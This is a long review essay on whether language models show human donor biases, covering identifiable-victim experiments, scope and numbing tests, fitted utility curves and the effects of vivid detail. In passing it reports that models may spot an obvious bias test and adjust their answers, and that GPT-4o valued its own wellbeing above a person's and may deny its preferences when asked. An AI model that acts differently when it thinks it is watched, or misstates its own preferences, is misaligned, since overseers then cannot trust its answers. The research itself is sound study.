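Raiyan calls the near-identical gifts at full detail "perfect quantity neglect". That is a fair description, but the result is weaker evidence of a mistake than Kogut and Ritov's original experiment. Unlike theirs, Raiyan's prompt doesn't fix the total cost of treatment, so a donor could sensibly give the same amount to one child and to eight. Giving 20 cents less to eight unnamed children than to one is harder to justify.

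Eight portraits also contain far more vivid detail than one, but the extra detail did not make the models give more. Part of the reason must be that some models give $5 to everyone.

The same experiment asked for ratings of distress ("worried", "upset") and empathic concern ("compassion", "tender"). Raiyan used these ratings in a mediation analysis to test the theory that, in people, distress rather than compassion drives giving to an identified victim. The analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through distress by multiplying how much the personal details raise reported distress by how much donations rise with each extra point of distress. By this estimate, about 27% of the effect on donations went through distress, about 6% through empathic concern, and the remaining two-thirds through neither.

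The order of the answers undermines this result. The prompt requires the model to write the donation before the ratings, so the distress rating cannot have raised the donation. The donation could plausibly have influenced the ratings, since a model that has just written "$5" is likely to continue with ratings that suit a generous donor. A model that reasons before answering may arrive at both together. Raiyan accepts that the ratings might reflect something inside the model, an imitation of what people would say, or the format of the prompt.

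### Six levels of detail

Experiment 9 adds personal details to the description of a single victim one at a time. The description starts as a bare mention, then becomes "a 7-year-old child", "a 7-year-old girl", "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl", "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali", and finally the full portrait.

Donations fell at the fourth step, where they should have risen if a name made the difference. The biggest rise, 38 cents, came when the age was added. Adding gender, name and town then reduced the average to $3.27, and a portrait mentioning the girl's braids, brother and village well brought it back up to $3.62. Raiyan describes $3.62 as close to the peak, which means the peak came with "a 7-year-old child", an unnamed child who drew at least as much money as the named girl in the portrait.

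Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes the victim look like a database entry, and that only a story makes her seem like a person again. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the swings are small on a scale with one-dollar steps.

The rise at the beginning is easier to explain, because a seven-year-old is more vulnerable to hunger than an adult. Raiyan concedes that the steps mix identification with vulnerability and that later experiments should separate them. The paper is also inconsistent about the starting point, which is "a person in need" in the main text and "a child" in the appendix. If the starting point was "a person in need", the step to "a 7-year-old child" turns a person of unknown age into a child, and on many moral views that is a reason to give more.

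The full portrait has a similar problem. Besides the braids and the brother, it includes medical information about how badly off Rokia is, since it gives her weight as 28 pounds, "far below what is healthy for a child her age".

### Answering "as a person would"

Experiments 2 to 10 all begin by telling the model that it is a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may be predicting how people behave, in which case its donations are evidence of what it has learned about donors and not of how it would judge a case itself. The models have learned about the identifiable victim effect, since they described it correctly about 94.5% of the time when Raiyan asked about it directly.

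The better recent studies complicate this objection because they find little or no effect in real donors. A model that imitated real donors accurately would therefore show little or no effect either. To produce gaps as large as those of Kimi K2.5 or Llama 3 70B Instruct, a model would have to imitate donors as psychology textbooks describe them.

Experiment 1 could have settled much of this, because it ran its letters with the participant instruction, with an instruction to act as an adviser, and with no role at all. But the paper reports only the combined results. The experiments on step-by-step reasoning and side-by-side comparison offer a rough substitute, since each includes an ordinary Rokia comparison under the participant instruction. The named child received 17 and 16 cents more in those comparisons, close to the 17 cents across all answers in Experiment 1, most of which came from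 the other two set-ups. Average gifts were lower, at about $2.90 compared with about $3.46 in Experiment 1. So the participant instruction seems to reduce gifts without much increasing the preference for Rokia. This evidence is thin, because a third comparison of the same kind, in the experiment on teaching, produced a gap of 36 cents, and averages over sixteen models could hide large changes in any one of them.

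Other work gives more reason to worry about assigned roles. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude in trust games, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. The assigned role, which was selfish, unselfish or unspecified, affected the answers much more than the choice of model. However, telling a model to be selfish is a much blunter instruction than asking it to answer as a person would.

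*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested milder roles, such as an age, a gender or an occupation, on four models and five decisions from economic games. Adding roles changed about 36% of the results, and the paper recommends leaving them out. Replacing a free choice of number with a fixed menu changed 55%. Raiyan's six-option menu, from $0 to $5, might therefore matter as much as the participant instruction. Every experiment uses such a menu except in one side-by-side condition.

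Another objection is that the money is imaginary. Raiyan answers that hypothetical gifts are standard in the human research, and that the paraphrases and the two temperatures provide partial evidence that the results don't depend on one wording. But Raiyan accepts that the amounts might reflect stable preferences, conventions about sounding generous, or cues in the prompt, and leaves the question open. The adviser version in Experiment 1 avoids some of the difficulty, because models really do advise people on how much to give.

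Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique since the paper appeared in April 2026.

### Where the child lives

In Experiment 10, the sick child is Emily from rural Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova, or Rokia from Mali. Each child's description has a matching statistical text about children in the same region. Models gave an average of $4.08 to Emily and $3.80 to Rokia. In response to the statistical texts, they gave an average of $2.88 for Appalachia and $2.80 for Mali, so distance reduced giving mostly when the child had a name and a portrait.

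The 28-cent difference between Emily and Rokia is small but hard to justify. Raiyan intended the profiles to match in severity, but Rokia, who received less, is the thinner child, at 28 pounds to Emily's 35. Medical care is also much cheaper in Mali than in the United States, which would be a reason to send the money there.

Raiyan attributes most of the difference to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to nearby children and $2.76 to distant ones. If each of the sixteen models counts equally, this model accounts for about 11 cents of the 28-cent difference. The rest must come from other models, though not from those that give everyone $5.

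The gap between named and statistical victims was $1.20 for Appalachia and $1.00 for Mali, much larger here than in Experiment 1. Richer portraits may be one cause, and a mismatch in the prompt may be another. The model is asked for money towards "the medical treatment described below". Emily is in a county hospital and needs treatment, but the statistical text about Appalachia mentions 500,000 children without adequate healthcare and describes no treatment to pay for. A model that gives less in the second case may just be reacting to this mismatch.

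### Whose side the model is on

Raiyan's prompt doesn't say who the donor is, and Emily is closer to the donor than Rokia only if the donor is American or similar. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) made the relationship explicit. They told a model that it was a particular kind of person, such as a white person or a person from Japan, and had it read another person's account of an event, such as feeling sad after a string of job rejections. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly that person had felt the emotion. The 6,050 accounts stayed the same while the race, nationality or religion of the two people changed.

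Models usually rated the emotion as stronger when the two people belonged to the same group. Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest gaps, with a difference of roughly 27 points out of 100 for race. Some patterns followed real conflicts. For example, the lowest rating for any pair of nationalities came when a model played a Palestinian judging an Israeli's feelings.

These gaps depend heavily on the assigned identity. When Hou and colleagues told the model to follow that identity strictly, the gap for nationality in Llama-3.1-8B grew by more than half, measured against the spread of the ratings. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were close to zero, and for religion the strict instruction reversed them. The ratings covered joy and pride as well as suffering, and they measured how strongly someone felt, not how much they deserved help. Hou and colleagues don't claim that the models empathise with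 anyone. Their results are good evidence that models have learned how human prejudice works and can reproduce it on request, but we can't infer much from them about how a model treats people without an assigned identity.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) assigned the models no role. Fourteen models each divided $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. The appeals were short, written by hand in the style of the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and carried names that suggested different races and genders. When the appeals were identical except for the name, most models split the money equally almost every time. The clearest exception was Grok 4.20, which did so in only about a third of the comparisons involving race.

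Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story, and rotated the names so that each group appeared with each story equally often. In the race comparisons, the models then almost never split the fund equally, and the average gap between white claimants and others grew from $36 to $121, just over 1% of the fund. Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious test for bias and adjust their answers, though he acknowledges that an equal split is also the right answer when only the names differ. These averages measure the size of each gap but not its direction, so random variation can only raise them, and the disguised test allows more of that variation.

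The direction of the bias also depended on whether the models rated or ranked claimants. The same models scored Black, Hispanic and Asian names slightly higher than white ones when rating claimants one at a time, but placed Asian names slightly lower when ranking claimants side by side. *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan) reports broadly similar, significant biases from 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people with different protected characteristics.

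### Better people, and people to blame

Describing someone as the victim of a wrong can also lead people to rate them as more moral, although the wrong reveals nothing about their character. Psychologists call this the virtuous victim effect. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models with a story about Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. In one version the classmate returns it, and in the other the classmate breaks it.

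Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, but every model rated her character higher when the iPad ended up broken. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human ratings rose by 0.5.

These results come from one story about a minor harm, with ten runs per version, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Liu also tried a story about sexual assault, but two models had already given the woman the maximum of nine points in the version where nothing happened to her, so their ratings could not increase. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable ratings for either version that included an assault.

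The iPad result matters more if judgments of character affect who gets help, and in Lukk's experiment they probably did. Models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff after months of weak sales, than to people who had caused it themselves, for instance by quitting a job. The second group received $691 more than people who blamed a problem such as their own drinking. People with such a problem received $795 more, on average, if they said they had started to deal with it, for example by entering treatment. These differences are several times larger than any that names produced, and they appeared consistently across models and formats.

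Unlike a person's name, the cause of their hardship may be relevant to whether they should get help, since some moral views hold that people have a weaker claim to help with problems they caused. A tenant in treatment may also be more likely to keep the home that the money pays for. But both tenants owe rent, and a reader who cares only about how badly off someone is would treat the sober tenant and the one who drinks the same way.

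## Whether concern grows with the number harmed and the seriousness of the harm

The experiments on named victims mostly hold the harm fixed and change who suffers it. To test whether a model's concern grows with the harm, researchers have to change the number of victims or the seriousness of the harm instead. Some studies make the model choose between a larger and a smaller group, others have it trade lives against other lives or other goods, and others show it a single case and ask for a rating or a donation.

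A model can look sensitive to numbers on one of these measures and indifferent on another. Suppose it rates the urgency of a flood at 95 out of 100 when 50 people will drown and at 96 when 500 will. Those ratings barely differ, but the model might still send the only boats to the 500 every time. In the published experiments, models respond most to numbers when they choose between groups and least when they see one case alone.

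### Choosing between two groups

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about a self-driving car that cannot avoid a fatal crash. In each scenario, participants choose between two outcomes, which may differ in how many people or pets die and in their age, sex and several other characteristics. Because the scenarios combine these features at random, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

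In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) put such scenarios to 52 models, most of which answered 10,000 or 50,000 of them. The score for group size is the probability of sparing the larger group minus the probability of sparing the smaller one. Humans scored about 0.6, so they spared the larger group roughly 80% of the time. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, GPT-4o about 0.7, and the Gemini models between 0.4 and 0.8. Only PaLM 2, an early Google model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, clearly favored the smaller group. Both scored −0.3, so they spared it about 65% of the time.

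All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, ran the test on 75 newer and older model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance from human preferences by about 21%. That distance combines nine features of the scenarios, and a model that always saves the larger group counts as further from human judgment than one that does so 80% of the time. The result therefore does not mean that larger models are more sensitive to the number of people harmed.

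Tests in which the model has to cause a death are harder to interpret. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A model that refuses to divert it may give five deaths no more weight than one, or it may treat killing as wrong. The second explanation is plausible for many models. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate their agreement with a range of statements from 1 to 7. One set included the claim that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Members of the public averaged 3.31 on this set, GPT-4 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.53. Most of the other models also fell below the public. Yet ten of the 15 agreed *more* than the public with statements about putting the general good above one's own interests. A model's refusal to sacrifice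 someone is therefore weak evidence about whether it gives weight to the number of people the sacrifice would save.

Even a perfect score for saving the larger group shows only which outcome the model ranks higher. A model could get that score whether it rates five deaths as five times as bad as one or as barely worse.

### Trading lives for lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the size of such preferences as well as their direction. They describe two states of the world to the model and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask each question repeatedly and in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" cancels out. This gives a probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*.

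They then fit a utility to each outcome. The method treats a utility as a bell curve with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*, as if the model's valuation wobbled a little each time it answered:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

The function Φ converts the gap between two average utilities, relative to their random variation, into the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. A gap of zero gives 50%, one gives 84%, and two gives 98%. If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. Across 23 models and 500 varied outcomes, utilities predicted the larger models' choices better. The largest models produced a cycle, in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

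To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied how many people from each country an outcome involved. They found that a logarithmic curve often fits the utilities very well:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Since ln 1 is zero, *b* is the utility of one life. The slope *a* sets how fast utility rises with further lives. Every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69 times *a*, so adding 10 people to a group of 10 counts for as much as adding 10,000 to a group of 10,000. If the curve describes how a model values lives, the model shows a very strong form of psychophysical numbing, because at large numbers the curve is much flatter than the square-root curve, on which 10,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as one.

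An exchange rate comes from setting two such curves equal. Suppose, for illustration, that the utility of *N* American lives is ln *N* and the utility of *N* Japanese lives is ln *N* + 2.3. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3. The American curve reaches 2.3 when *N* is *e*^2.3, or about 10, so ten American lives equal one Japanese life. In general:

*N*(US) = exp[ (*a*(Japan) × ln *N*(Japan) + *b*(Japan) − *b*(US)) / *a*(US) ]

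Mazeika and colleagues report a rate of roughly ten to one for GPT-4o. The model also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, though the researchers say it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

These figures depend as much on how little the model responds to the number of lives as on how strongly it favours one nationality, so they are not enough to show extreme favouritism. When both curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of (*b*(Japan) − *b*(US)) / *a*. The flatter the curve, the more American lives it takes to make up for a given preference for Japan. If every utility has a spread of 1 and the slope is 1, a ten-to-one rate means that the model would save one Japanese person over one American about 95% of the time. With a slope of 0.2, the same rate means that it would do so only 63% of the time.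 A model that ignored numbers and leaned very slightly towards Japan would have an infinite exchange rate. Anyone quoting such a rate should therefore also give the slope.

A single rate can also mislead when the slopes differ, because the rate then changes with the number of lives. If the Japanese curve in the example has a slope of 0.8 and the American curve still has a slope of 1, one Japanese life still equals ten American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives equal only about 2,500 American lives, or 2.5 each.

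Later work has reproduced the consistency of the choices but questioned what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, but the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. Mazeika and colleagues had been more optimistic, because the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. That result compares one stated preference with another, though, so it is weak evidence of how a model would act.

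*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) objects that the preferences may not belong to the model at all. It found that the context in which a model is deployed changes which countries it prefers. An exchange rate requires the size of each preference to stay stable, as well as the order. If the order changes with the context, the claim that "GPT-4o trades ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes only GPT-4o's answers to one kind of prompt.

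### Why choices between certain outcomes cannot fix the curve

The logarithmic curve is weaker evidence of numbing than the exchange rate is evidence of a preference between countries. As Mazeika and colleagues explain in their background section, preferences determine a utility function only up to a monotonic transformation, which is any rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order. For the two illustrative curves with equal slopes, raising *e* to the power of each utility turns the American curve from ln *N* into *N* and the Japanese curve from ln *N* + 2.3 into about 10*N*. Both are now straight lines, on which the ten-thousandth life adds as much utility as the first, so the numbing has disappeared. The new curves still rank every outcome as before, and one Japanese life is still valued the same as ten American lives.

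The fitting method infers the curvature from how consistently the model chooses one outcome over another. Suppose a model chooses saving 20 people over saving 10 in 90% of conversations, and also chooses saving 20,000 over saving 10,000 in 90%. If the random spread in utility is the same for every outcome, the two gaps in utility must be equal, and the curve has to be logarithmic. A straight line fits these answers just as well if the spread grows in proportion to the number of people, which the formula permits because each outcome has its own spread. The logarithmic curve would mean that the model gives less weight to each additional life, while the straight line would mean that it gives every life equal weight but distinguishes 10,000 from 20,000 only as reliably as 10 from 20.

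Gambles can separate the two readings. A researcher can offer a model a choice between saving 10,000 people for certain and a coin toss that saves either 1,000 or 100,000. If the model values lives on a logarithmic curve, the two options are equal, because the average of ln 1,000 and ln 100,000 is ln 10,000. If it values them on a straight line, the coin toss is worth 50,500 lives on average, about five times as much as the certain option. A model that treats the options as equal is numbed in the relevant sense, and no pattern of wavering can account for that result.

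Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility that a model's choices implied for a gamble with the average utility of the gamble's possible results, and found that the two were closer in larger models. This suggests that the fitted scale carries some information beyond the order of the outcomes. But they report one average error per model over a general set of outcomes, and their example of a gamble is a 50% chance of $100, so the result doesn't show that ten thousand further lives add no more than ten do. Gambles over lives would also need careful wording, since people in the disease problem accept or reject the same gamble depending on whether it mentions lives saved or deaths.

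### Giving to one crisis at a time

In Raiyan's seventh experiment, the model reads a single case describing 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children facing severe hunger in Mali, then decides how much of an imaginary $5 to donate. Across 2,492 answers, the average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million, a fall of nearly 28%.

Donations fell, which doesn't fit Raiyan's description of the result as psychophysical numbing, since numbing would make them rise more and more slowly. A decline is further from the standard of responsiveness than no change would be. The spread of gifts at each end was about 90 cents, so the decline from one end to the other is fairly large, with a *d* of about 1.

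Part of the fall comes from how the victims are described rather than how many there are. The text for a single victim describes "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the example for a large group gives neither names nor ages. The first step up from one victim therefore also removes the child's name and age, and age was the detail that raised donations most in Raiyan's experiment on levels of description. But this can't account for the whole result. The overall average was about $2.86, so if each group size received the same number of answers, the four sizes between the extremes averaged about $2.88. Donations then fell by around 40 cents between Amara and these groups, and by another 50 cents between these groups and three million children.

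The more basic problem is that the experiment measures donations, and a donor whose $5 buys the same help in every case can reasonably give the same amount each time. Raiyan says that a rational agent's response should be linear, or at least rise with the number of victims. That would be reasonable for a judgment of how bad the famine is, but it makes little sense for a donation, especially when the options stop at $5. If donations were proportional and three million children warranted the full $5, one child would warrant less than 0.0002 cents.

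A gift that *shrinks* as the crisis grows is harder to defend. A donor might reason that a large famine already attracts other donors, or that the money will reach no one in particular. The prompt gives some support to the second reason, because it doesn't specify what $5 would buy. It also includes an instruction to answer as a person would, and a model trained on text about compassion fading in large disasters might reproduce that pattern. The model doesn't have to judge how bad the situation is before choosing an amount. Afterwards, it rates how upsetting the situation was on a scale from 1 to 5. That rating is closer to a measure of concern, but the reported results cover only the donations.

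Some versions of the text add a comparison, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. These comparisons raised gifts for the two largest groups but did not remove the decline. The increase is weak evidence that the decline occurs partly because a bare number gives little sense of scale.

The models also differed widely. The number of victims explained a third of the variation in gifts from one Llama 3 70B model and none of the variation for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B. Raiyan describes those two as showing total neglect of scale. That label is doubtful for Granite, which gave nearly everyone $5. Across all the models, a logarithmic curve in the number of victims explained 6% of the variation, and a straight line explained 2%.

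### The same amounts, alone and side by side

A study of money gives the clearest evidence that single ratings can mislead. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how happy or unhappy they would feel, from −50 to +50, about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. The models rated each amount in a separate conversation in one condition and rated all the amounts together in a list in another.

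The researchers described the ratings with a power curve, with the rating proportional to the amount raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 means ten times the money gets ten times the rating, and an exponent near 0 means the amount hardly affects the rating. When nine instruction-tuned models rated amounts alone, the exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37. When two of those models, gpt-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts side by side, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

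| Exponent | Where it occurred | Effect of ten times the money on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lowest, rated alone | 1.02 times as strong |
| 0.37 | Highest, rated alone | 2.3 times as strong |
| 0.87 | Lowest, side by side | 7.4 times as strong |
| 0.98 | Highest, side by side | 9.5 times as strong |

In a third condition, the model received each amount separately, along with its own earlier ratings, and the exponents fell between those of the other two conditions, at about 0.34 to 0.56. The pattern also appeared when the question was about rising and falling share prices.

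The same models distinguished between the amounts when they had to choose. Five of the nine, including both models from the side-by-side test, accepted a gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the certain sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. They couldn't have done this if they treated £2 and £10 as much the same. The flat ratings probably arose because a prompt that mentions only £2 doesn't show whether that is a large or small amount in this test, so the model gives a rating that suits "winning money".

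The near-perfect side-by-side ratings are also somewhat suspect. A list of amounts makes it obvious that the amount is what varies, so a model can spread its answers evenly along the scale without judging how good each win would be. Marks and Vollberg note that the list may let a model calibrate its ratings against one another. Neither condition reveals a true curve behind the answers.

These results may not apply to deaths, because the models were rating their own imagined feelings about small sums of money. Ratings of deaths could be even flatter. Losing £2 leaves plenty of room on a scale for worse losses, but a single death may already belong near the end of any scale that stops at "very unhappy" or "extremely upsetting". A model that rates one death 48 out of 50 can add only two points for three million more. Eight of the nine models also gave weaker ratings to losses than to equal gains,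 the reverse of what people's choices usually show. If that carried over to harm, a model would react more to the lives a plan saves than to an equal number of deaths it causes, but bets of a few pounds are not enough evidence to assume so.

Ratings that stay flat as the harm grows are weak evidence that a model's concern stays flat if each case was shown in a separate conversation. A researcher who wants to know whether a model judges 10,000 deaths to be worse than 1,000 should also show it both numbers in the same conversation.

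### Paying for a larger benefit

Alexander and Kling used votes instead of rating scales. They told six models to advise a household on whether to accept a yearly tax that would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. They varied how much the plan improved the water and whether it did so in the household's own river basin, a distant basin of the same size, or a region about 25 times as large that included the home. Each model voted ten times at each of ten tax levels between $20 and $3,000. They took the amount at which "yes" votes fell below half as the most that the model would advise paying.

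The oldest and smallest models failed before scope could be tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" in all 600 of its first-round votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000, so no value could be estimated from its votes. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rejected high taxes. In every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, they advised paying at least as much for the whole region as for the local basin within it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o advised paying less for the region in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a value of $1,620 for the local basin and $919 for the region that contains it.

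Passing this test is compatible with very little sensitivity to size. Alexander and Kling also estimated the amounts with a fitted curve, which gives these figures for the simplest improvement at an income of $75,000:

| | Local basin | Region about 25 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 |
| Surveyed households | $316 | $300 |

Both models advised paying about 27% more for 25 times the area. For the other two improvements, Sonnet 5's estimates were slightly lower for the region, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The households in the original survey were no more responsive than the models.

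A family has a good reason for this pattern, because it can swim and fish in the nearby river and may never see the others. The models' answers appear to reflect the same reason, since they always advised paying less for a distant basin than for a local one. That reason does not apply to how bad deaths are, so these results are only an indirect guide to how the models would judge a larger disaster. They do show that newer models can avoid the crudest error, putting a lower value on strictly more of a good thing.

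Alexander and Kling are cautious in their conclusions. The models pass some comparisons by default because the taxes stop at $3,000. A model could also pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without weighing the benefits. And the models may have learned from economics papers how they are expected to answer a scope test.

### How serious the harm is

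A judge can also fail to respond to *how badly* people suffer. While building *UtilityBench*, a test of whether models avoid serious mistakes, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judgments of severity. They gathered 15,000 questions from existing tests in areas such as medicine, law, programming and mathematics. Half have no proper answer, so a model should decline to answer them. Language models acting as judges saw the questions four at a time and picked the ones where a wrong response would have the worst and the mildest consequences. Lei and colleagues used many such picks to calculate a score for how serious a wrong response to each question would be.

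Twenty-five people made the same kind of judgment about 1,500 of the questions. The human and model rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement rose as the researchers pooled more human or model judgments, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in individual answers.

This is decent evidence that models know roughly which harms people consider serious, though it is weaker than 0.71 might sound because the questions cover such a wide range. A wrong dose of medicine obviously matters more than a slip in a practice algebra problem, and a judge who got only those contrasts right would already agree fairly well with people. The ranking also combines how many people an error would affect, how likely it is to hurt them, and how badly. A cleaner test would involve one victim, hold the probability of harm fixed, and vary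 only the injury, from a broken wrist to a lost leg to death, or only how long the pain lasts.

The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* come close to testing the effect of duration. For some comparisons, Mazeika and colleagues measured a person's wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a health economics unit that counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. They fitted the same logarithmic curve to these quantities. Taken literally, the curve implies that going from one good year to two is worth as much as going from ten to twenty. But they used the unit to compare whose wellbeing GPT-4o valued more, and found that it valued its own above that of a middle-class American. The doubts about the curvature for lives also apply equally to years.

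Another result from *UtilityBench* fits the contrast between judging cases alone and together. Lei and colleagues instructed four models to consider the risk of each question before deciding whether to answer it. They scored the models from 0 to 1, penalizing more serious errors more heavily. The instruction raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.144 and Qwen3.7 Plus's by less than 0.004. For three of the four models, a simple reminder that they could decline to answer worked better. Lei and colleagues suggest that models struggle to estimate how serious an error would be when they see a question in isolation. Alternatively, the models may have judged the risk well enough but not acted on it.

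### How models represent numbers

One possible cause of flat responses is how models represent numbers internally. A model turns each word or number it reads into a long list of values, which we can picture as a point in space. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the points for numbers from 1 to 1,000 in small Llama and Mistral models. The distances followed the ratio between two numbers much more closely than the difference between them, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. In the Llama layers where this pattern was strongest, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while even spacing explained 14% to 32%. A small Qwen model gave a similar but weaker result.

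This compressed spacing likely comes from ordinary text, which mentions small numbers much more often than large ones. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in half a million web documents and found that their frequency falls steadily as they grow. When small numbers are more common, a system can encode numbers most efficiently by spacing the small ones farther apart and the large ones closer together. The compression was just as strong in the base version of Llama, before any instruction tuning. If a model used this scale to judge a disaster, it would treat each tenfold increase in deaths as an equal step, much as the utility curves for lives suggest.

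But the spacing does not determine how a model uses numbers. Llama's instruction-tuned version compared pairs of numerals with 99.9% accuracy despite its compressed scale. Mistral, which has the same kind of scale, got only half of these comparisons right because it kept choosing the same position in the list. On harder questions, such as whether three dozen is more than twenty-eight, Llama made more mistakes when the ratio between the quantities was small, as people do. Mistral's mistakes depended more on the absolute difference. Both models also had logarithmic scales for durations and distances, but did no better than chance when asked which of two was larger. This may reflect trouble converting units, such as days into years.

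Cacioli also shifted the model's internal values along the direction that tracks the size of a number. In an early layer of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is modest, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as a shift in a random direction did, although the effect was under three percentage points. In a late layer, where the pattern is strongest, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one. The late layers might still use the information in a way this method can't detect, since it tests only one direction at a time.

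These models are small, and numbers up to 1,000 are far smaller than a figure like three million hungry children. A compressed number scale also doesn't fully explain the money ratings. It could explain why Kimi K2.5's ratings are flat when it sees each sum alone, but not why they become nearly proportional when the same sums appear in a list.

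## Vivid and emotional detail

A reporter can write that a flood has trapped 50 people in their homes, or can make the account more vivid by describing the cold water, the dark and the shouting.

Vividness is easy to confuse with identification and with information about the harm. A text can name a victim without making her suffering vivid, or describe a scream vividly without identifying who screamed. Information is harder to separate from vividness, because a vivid detail such as water up to a victim's chin can also show how much danger she is in. A clean test would give the water level in both versions, using plain words in one and sensory detail in the other. Experiments on language models have mostly added words to a text instead, so their results depend on the information in those words.

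### Screams on a recording

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone must either follow or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The emotional version adds "their terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording". GPT-4o wrote emotional versions of 138 dilemmas, and the researchers checked them by hand. The added detail always describes suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, so the researchers expected models to choose to break the rule more often.

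Each model answered each version 60 times, with three phrasings of the question, two orders of the options and ten repeats. The researchers then calculated what they call the contextual preference shift:

shift = P(break the rule, with the detail) − P(break the rule, without it)

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers to the plain version and in 21 of 60 answers to the emotional one. The probabilities are 0.25 and 0.35, so the shift is 10 percentage points. The model's overall shift is the average of these shifts over all the dilemmas.

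Sauter and Schirmer also tested versions that spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule or replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. Across all three kinds of change, most models moved 5 to 15 points towards breaking the rule. The shifts for emotional detail were mostly in the lower half of that range. On the dilemmas that had all three versions, they averaged from 4.0 points for Meta's models to 8.2 for OpenAI's. In dilemmas about killing, emotional detail moved the models by an average of 4.7 points.

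Some of this shift may have nothing to do with emotion. The emotional versions average 49 words and the plain ones 36, and the study did not test the effect of adding 13 irrelevant words. In the plain versions, most models chose to break the rule less than half the time, so anything that made their answers more random would raise that rate towards half and look like a shift towards breaking the rule.

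Randomness probably explains only part of the result, however. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a line across the 22 models, in which the rate of rule-breaking with emotional detail is 0.12 plus 0.87 times the rate without it. The line predicts that emotional detail raises a 30% rate to about 38% and a 50% rate to about 55%, whereas randomness alone would leave the 50% rate unchanged.

Emotional detail shifted people's answers at least as much as it shifted the typical model's. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, each participant saw only one version of each dilemma. The share who chose to break the rule rose from 57% to 67% with emotional detail, a shift of 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). Participants were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the effect. The models tended to shift on different dilemmas from people. Across the 20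 dilemmas, the correlation between a model's shifts and the human ones ranged from −0.33 to 0.61, and for most models it was low enough to be due to chance.

These shifts are probably not errors. Readers of the plain version already know that the hostages are frightened, but screams on a recording also suggest that the gang is hurting them now. Someone who became more willing to act on that evidence could be reasoning well. Sauter and Schirmer describe the changes to the scenario as morally relevant, and they leave open how sensitive to them a model should be rather than calling the shifts mistakes.

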